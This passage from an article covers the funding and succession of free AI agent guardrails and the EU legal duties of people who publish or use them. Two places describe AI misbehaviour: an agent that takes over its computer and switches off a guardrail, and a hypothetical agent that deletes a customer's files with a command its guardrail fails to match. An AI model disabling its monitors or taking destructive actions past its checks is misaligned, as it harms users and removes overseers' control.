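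When Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit in April, it called moving the project to a foundation its "aspiration". It was in contact with OWASP's agent security group, the Linux Foundation's LF AI & Data Foundation, and working groups of the Coalition for Secure AI, but it didn't choose one or set a date. It is unclear whether the toolkit has moved since.

The MIT licence already lets anyone copy the toolkit, so putting a foundation in charge would benefit users mainly by sharing control of the name and the releases. A company that competes with Microsoft could then help decide which agent frameworks the toolkit supports. If Microsoft lost interest, other members could publish fixes under the existing package names, which a fork can't do.

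The proxy agentgateway has already made such a move. The Agentic AI Foundation, another part of the Linux Foundation, has hosted it since 4 June, and its developers released version 1.7.0, which inspects tool outputs by default, on 27 October. The release came less than five months after the move, so it shows only that the move didn't interrupt the work.

In September NVIDIA launched an open safety platform for agents, which combines software that contains an agent with separate hardware that monitors it (Bosch, 2026, *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform to Put Guardrails Around Autonomous AI*). Separate hardware has a clear advantage because an agent that takes over its own computer could switch off a guardrail running there. The design also suits NVIDIA's business. NVIDIA earns most of its money from hardware, and free software that works best with special equipment may help sell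 that equipment.

NVIDIA also releases OpenShell for free under the Apache 2.0 license. The Agent Security Index's *AI agent runtime security platforms in 2026* (2026) describes it as a sandbox for each agent, with limits set in a policy file. If NVIDIA stopped working on OpenShell, other programmers could continue it, but they would find it much harder to replace a hardware monitor.

### ROOST and grants

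ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that develops free safety software, mainly for online platforms dealing with abuse. At its launch in February 2025, it announced more than $27 million in funding for its first four years, with backers including Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and several charitable foundations. That is nearly $7 million a year, over 500 times the value of the maintainer's 200 hours.

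ROOST also runs a community of safety practitioners who explore open models. OpenAI is a partner in it, and according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the company has committed to using members' feedback and working with them on future releases. This gives users a way to report problems but doesn't give ROOST control of the model. OpenAI, which trained gpt-oss-safeguard, decides whether to train a successor. If it stops, Apache 2.0 allows ROOST or anyone else to continue from the published weights if they can pay for the computing power.

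Governments fund some open-source work too. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency has funded work on curl. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, an MIT-licensed tool for testing models and agents, and released a new version on 7 November. It is unclear whether any grant has paid for maintaining an agent guardrail.

Small guardrails are poorly suited to grants. Funders usually look for software that many other programs depend on, and a package like *obex* may have few users even if it is well made. The sums are also small by a funder's standards. A grant of 24,000 dollars would pay for two years of the maintainer's work, but if the application and reports took 40 hours, they would take up a tenth of the funded time. Less time would go to paperwork if one grant went to an organisation that looks after 20 guardrails.

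### What a small team can arrange early

The most useful step is to give a second person the right to publish releases. On PyPI, a project's sole owner can do this in a few minutes by making a colleague an owner too. The lesser role of "maintainer" isn't enough, because it lets someone upload releases but not add anyone else. If the sole owner disappears without doing this, a volunteer who wants the package name must show, among other things, that she is unreachable and that the project has had no release for twelve months.

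A second publishing account gives thieves another target. If each account had a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, adding one would raise the project's risk from 1% to about 2%. But if each person also had a 25% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the other, adding a second person would raise the chance that somebody can still publish after three years from 42% to 67%. For most projects, the second account is worth the added risk, as long as its holder has contributed for some time and the maintainer knows who they are.

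The team could require two people to approve every release, so that an attacker couldn't publish one with a single stolen account. But if only two people can approve releases, the project can't publish once either leaves, and the chance that both are still there after three years is 18%. If three people can approve releases and any two are enough, the chance that at least two remain is 38%. A team that adopts such a rule should therefore also agree on how to replace someone who leaves.

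A succession note should tell the next maintainer how to make a release, which accounts the project uses, who pays for its web domain and who may take over. Passwords belong in a password manager that a second person can open, since a note in the repository is public. GitHub lets a user name a successor, who can archive or transfer that user's public repositories after the user's death. This doesn't cover PyPI, so the package needs a second owner there.

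The web domain belongs in the note because losing it can expose the package to attack. In 2022 the maintainer of ctx, a small Python package, had an email address on a domain that had expired. An attacker bought the domain, used the address to reset the maintainer's PyPI password, and published versions of ctx that stole passwords and keys. PyPI now checks for expired domains, but renewing the domain is safer than relying on that check.

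Finally, the team can state how long it will support the guardrail. Python's developers do this for each version of the language, which gets security fixes for about five years. The maintainer of a small rule-based package might promise security fixes until the end of 2028 and no new features. If the package needs two hours of work a month, she can decide whether she has about 50 hours to give before she makes the promise. A company that uses the package then knows when to look for a replacement or offer to pay for an extension.

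If nobody has taken over by that date, she should publish a final release, note in its description that support has ended, and then archive the project on GitHub and PyPI.

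## Legal duties of those who publish and use free guardrails

A maintainer who promises security fixes until the end of 2028 chooses that duty, but the law can impose others regardless of her licence. In the European Union, her legal duties depend mainly on whether she makes money from the guardrail. Most legal duties fall on companies that build the guardrail into something they sell.

### What "as is" disclaims

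Under the MIT licence, the author provides the software "as is". The author does not promise that the guardrail works, suits any particular purpose or avoids infringing other people's rights, and declines liability for any damage it causes. A retail chain that installs *obex* accepts these terms, which apply even if the guardrail lets through a refund it should have blocked and the chain loses 900 dollars.

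Apache 2.0 has similar clauses, but they apply only as far as the law allows. A contributor may still be liable for conduct such as deliberate or grossly negligent acts. A vendor may sell a warranty for an Apache-licensed guardrail, but only in its own name and if it protects the other contributors from any resulting claims.

A licence generally does not bind a stranger whose files an agent deletes, because the stranger is not a party to it. It also cannot override laws that protect people regardless of what they agreed. German law, for example, does not let anyone exclude liability for intentional harm in advance, so an author who hid malware in a guardrail could not rely on the MIT licence's liability disclaimer.

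US law is more permissive of these clauses. Section 2-316 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, lets sellers exclude implied warranties with words such as "as is". But section 2-719 presumes that a limit on damages for personal injury from consumer goods is unfair. Courts disagree about how far the Code applies to software, and its application to software that was not sold is even less certain.

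### When a free guardrail counts as commercial

The Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), sets security requirements for hardware and software supplied in the EU. It covers free software only if the publisher supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. Charging a price is the clearest case. Using the software to sell other services also counts, as does requiring users' personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability.

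The European Commission's guidance on these tests, published on 27 July 2026, does not bind courts, but national authorities will probably follow it. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, an author may add a donation link or offer separate paid training without making the software commercial. But donations count as a price if users must in practice donate to get the program or some of its features.

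The licence key once planned for *Guardian Runtime* would have made it commercial, because users would have paid for checks above the free allowance. *Agent Guardrail*, a free library with an optional paid service, is harder to classify. If the authorities saw the library as a way to sell that service, the library's author would have a manufacturer's duties.

A guardrail that customers reach only over a network is usually a service outside the Act, but the Act does cover a hosted check that the manufacturer runs as a necessary part of a program customers install.

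### Three publishers under the Cyber Resilience Act

| | Unpaid individual | Foundation acting as a steward | Company selling an open-core guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Outside the Act | Steward of the free guardrail | Manufacturer of the paid edition |
| Main duties | None | A security policy and cooperation with authorities | Risk assessment, secure design, updates and documentation |
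| Reporting | Voluntary | Depends on its role in development | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| Minimum support | None | None | Five years, or the expected period of use if shorter |
| Maximum fine | None | None | 15 million euros or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The Act does not apply to an individual who publishes a free guardrail, even if companies use it in their products or pay her to add a feature. If she also sells a paid edition, she becomes the manufacturer of that edition, but the Act still does not cover the free one. People who send her patches but don't control the project have no duties for it.

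An open-source software steward is an organisation that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use and keeps the project viable. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts agentgateway, is a likely example. Companies can be stewards too, and Orrick reports that a company with both a free and a paid edition of its software has a steward's duties for the free one. The European Commission confirms that stewards face no administrative fines under the Act.

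The boundary is still unclear for organisations that help a project only occasionally. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, complains in *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) that the Commission did not exempt such organisations. Microsoft's position is also uncertain. It gives away the Agent Governance Toolkit and could be its steward, but it would be the manufacturer if authorities decided the toolkit is a means of selling Foundry.

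The open-core company's main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Its paid edition must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities at release and must be secure by default. A guardrail that allows every action until someone writes a rule would be hard to defend as secure by default. The company must also list the product's components, including at least its direct dependencies. This list is quick to produce for a package with no direct dependencies.

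Security updates must normally be free, and each one must remain available for at least ten years. The company must also give users a contact point that is not limited to automated tools, so it couldn't leave all vulnerability reports to a chatbot.

Some guardrails may face stricter assessment, usually by an outside body, because the Act classes firewalls and intrusion-prevention systems as important products. A product's class depends on its core function. A paid proxy that blocks an agent's network traffic might count as a firewall, but a library that checks refunds against a limit probably would not. Manufacturers of open-source products in this class may assess their own products if they publish the technical documentation.

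### Reporting since September 2026

Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. This duty also covers products already on the market. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available, and the final report on a severe incident is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

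A malicious release like LiteLLM's in October would count as a severe incident if it came from a manufacturer, because it put harmful code on users' machines. A flaw that a researcher reports privately triggers the duty only if there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it.

The reports go through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, notes that the platform does not yet record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability. The reporting deadline runs from that moment, so the manufacturer should record it separately.

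A one-person company that sells a guardrail has the same reporting deadlines as a large one. Authorities cannot fine micro or small enterprises for missing the 24-hour deadline, but can fine them for missing the 72-hour one. If the owner is away for a week, someone else needs access to the reporting account.

As the Act is worded, the reporting duty appears to start later for stewards than for manufacturers, in December 2027, because the European Union brought forward the start date of the article on manufacturers' reports but not of the article that extends the duty to stewards.

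### Checking a free component

From December 2027, a manufacturer that builds a free guardrail into its product must take reasonable care that the guardrail doesn't weaken the product's security. How much checking this requires depends on the risk. Suitable checks include reading the guardrail's update history, searching public vulnerability databases and running security tests. The update history of Vigil, an abandoned scanner, would count against it.

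If the manufacturer finds a vulnerability in the guardrail, it must tell the maintainer and fix the problem in its own product. If it writes a fix, it must share the code with the maintainer. This could help unpaid maintainers, though the Act does not require them to accept or publish the code.

The manufacturer has to handle vulnerabilities in its product for the whole support period, so a company that ships an archived guardrail such as LLM Guard may have to maintain its own copy for five years.

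### Liability for defective software

The Cyber Resilience Act sets duties that authorities enforce, while the EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, gives injured people a right to compensation. Member states must apply the directive through their own laws from 9 December 2026. Products on the market before then remain under the 1985 rules.

The new Directive expressly treats software as a product, including software that people use online. An injured person must prove that a defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Manufacturers cannot avoid this liability through a contract or licence.

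Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company is liable for defects in the software, and the unpaid author is not. When a company sells a guardrail as a component, that company and the maker of the finished product can both be liable for the full loss.

Under the Directive, a court judging whether a product is defective must take into account any failure to prevent damage if that is the product's whole purpose. A vendor that advertises a paid guardrail as protection against destructive commands would therefore find it hard to argue that customers shouldn't have expected it to stop one.

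Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, including injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction of data not used for professional purposes. A business that loses its customer database has to rely on its contract with the vendor or on other national law.

### Guardrails under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies to "AI systems", which infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Its introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. *obex* therefore almost certainly isn't an AI system, and neither is a Python function that compares a refund with 100 dollars. Guard models are AI systems because they learn from examples how to classify text.

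The Act does not settle whether rules written by AI should be treated like handwritten ones. *Aigis* generates some of its detectors automatically, so people did not write all of its rules. But the program applies a finished detector in the same way as a handwritten one, without inferring anything new, so treating the two alike seems more sensible.

The AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, except for prohibited practices, high-risk systems and systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots that must disclose that they are AI. The exemption also does not cover components that the publisher charges for. The Apache 2.0 licence for gpt-oss-safeguard fits the exemption well, but Llama Guard's licence probably doesn't, because it restricts who may use the model and for what.

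A guard model could itself be high-risk under the AI Act. If its publisher intends it as a safety component for an agent that helps run an electricity network, the Act's open-source exemption no longer applies. A purely rule-based guardrail for the same agent would remain outside the Act, although a failure of either could cause the same blackout.

A company that sells a high-risk system must normally have a written agreement with its component suppliers that specifies the information and help they will provide. Publishers of free open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The seller must still meet all the requirements for its own system, even if the guardrail's author doesn't answer its questions.

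Most high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so the current start date needs checking.

### Duties that stay with the company running the agent

A retail chain that runs *obex* on its own servers does not supply it to anyone, so the chain has no manufacturer's duties under the Cyber Resilience Act. It is still responsible to its customers for what its agent does.

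EU consumer law normally gives an online shop 14 days to repay a customer who withdraws from a purchase, though the shop may wait until it has the goods or proof that the customer has sent them. The deadline does not change if a guardrail fails closed and holds the refund in a queue, so the shop needs staff who can clear the queue in time.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires the chain to protect customers' personal data, including data in the guardrail's logs. If the chain uses a high-risk system, for example to screen job applicants, the AI Act requires it to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep logs for at least six months. A guardrail can help with these tasks, but the chain remains legally responsible for them.

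### A deletion that the guardrail missed

Suppose a programmer in Spain publishes a small guardrail under the MIT licence and earns nothing from it. The guardrail blocks commands that delete files outside a chosen folder. A German company builds it into a paid desktop agent that tidies people's files, and releases the product in the EU in March 2028.

A customer asks the agent to remove duplicate photographs. The agent writes its delete command in an unusual form that the guardrail's pattern doesn't match, and erases ten years of family pictures and her freelance business records. Recovering the pictures costs her 1,200 euros, and recovering the records costs 3,000.

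She can claim the 1,200 euros from the German company under the Product Liability Directive. The company cannot defend itself by blaming the free component. It might argue that nobody could have discovered the flaw with the knowledge available at the time, but that argument would be difficult to make if a simple test with different delete commands would have found it. The Directive does not cover the 3,000 euros, because she used those records for work. Whether she can recover that sum depends on her contract and national law.

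A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and decision logs. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Good logs would also help the company if the customer had switched the guardrail off.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the company has to show that it assessed the product's risks and took reasonable care in choosing the guardrail. If an attacker caused the deletion with a prompt injection, the company probably has to report an exploited vulnerability within 24 hours of learning of it. If the agent made a mistake without being attacked, the company may still have to report a severe incident, since that category isn't limited to attacks. It must also fix any vulnerability it finds and send the programmer the code for the fix.

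The programmer has no duties under the Cyber Resilience Act and no liability under the Directive. Her guardrail only follows written rules, so the AI Act doesn't apply to it. The German company accepted the MIT terms, so it would struggle to recover its costs from her. The customer never accepted those terms and could try to sue the programmer for negligence under national law, but would probably have to show that someone who gave away a program owed her a duty of care.

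If the programmer had sold the company a paid edition, she would be the manufacturer of a component, with reporting deadlines and liability to the customer. If the German company paid the claim, it could seek a share from her. The Directive lets the company waive that right in its contract with her, provided her business was a micro or small enterprise when she supplied the software.

Now suppose the agent belonged to an accounting firm and deleted its clients' tax files. The firm could not claim under the Directive, and the agent's terms of sale might limit the firm's compensation to the price of a year's subscription. Losing personal data counts as a breach under the GDPR even without an attacker. The firm would have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the loss, unless the loss was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk, for example because the firm could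 quickly restore the files from a backup.
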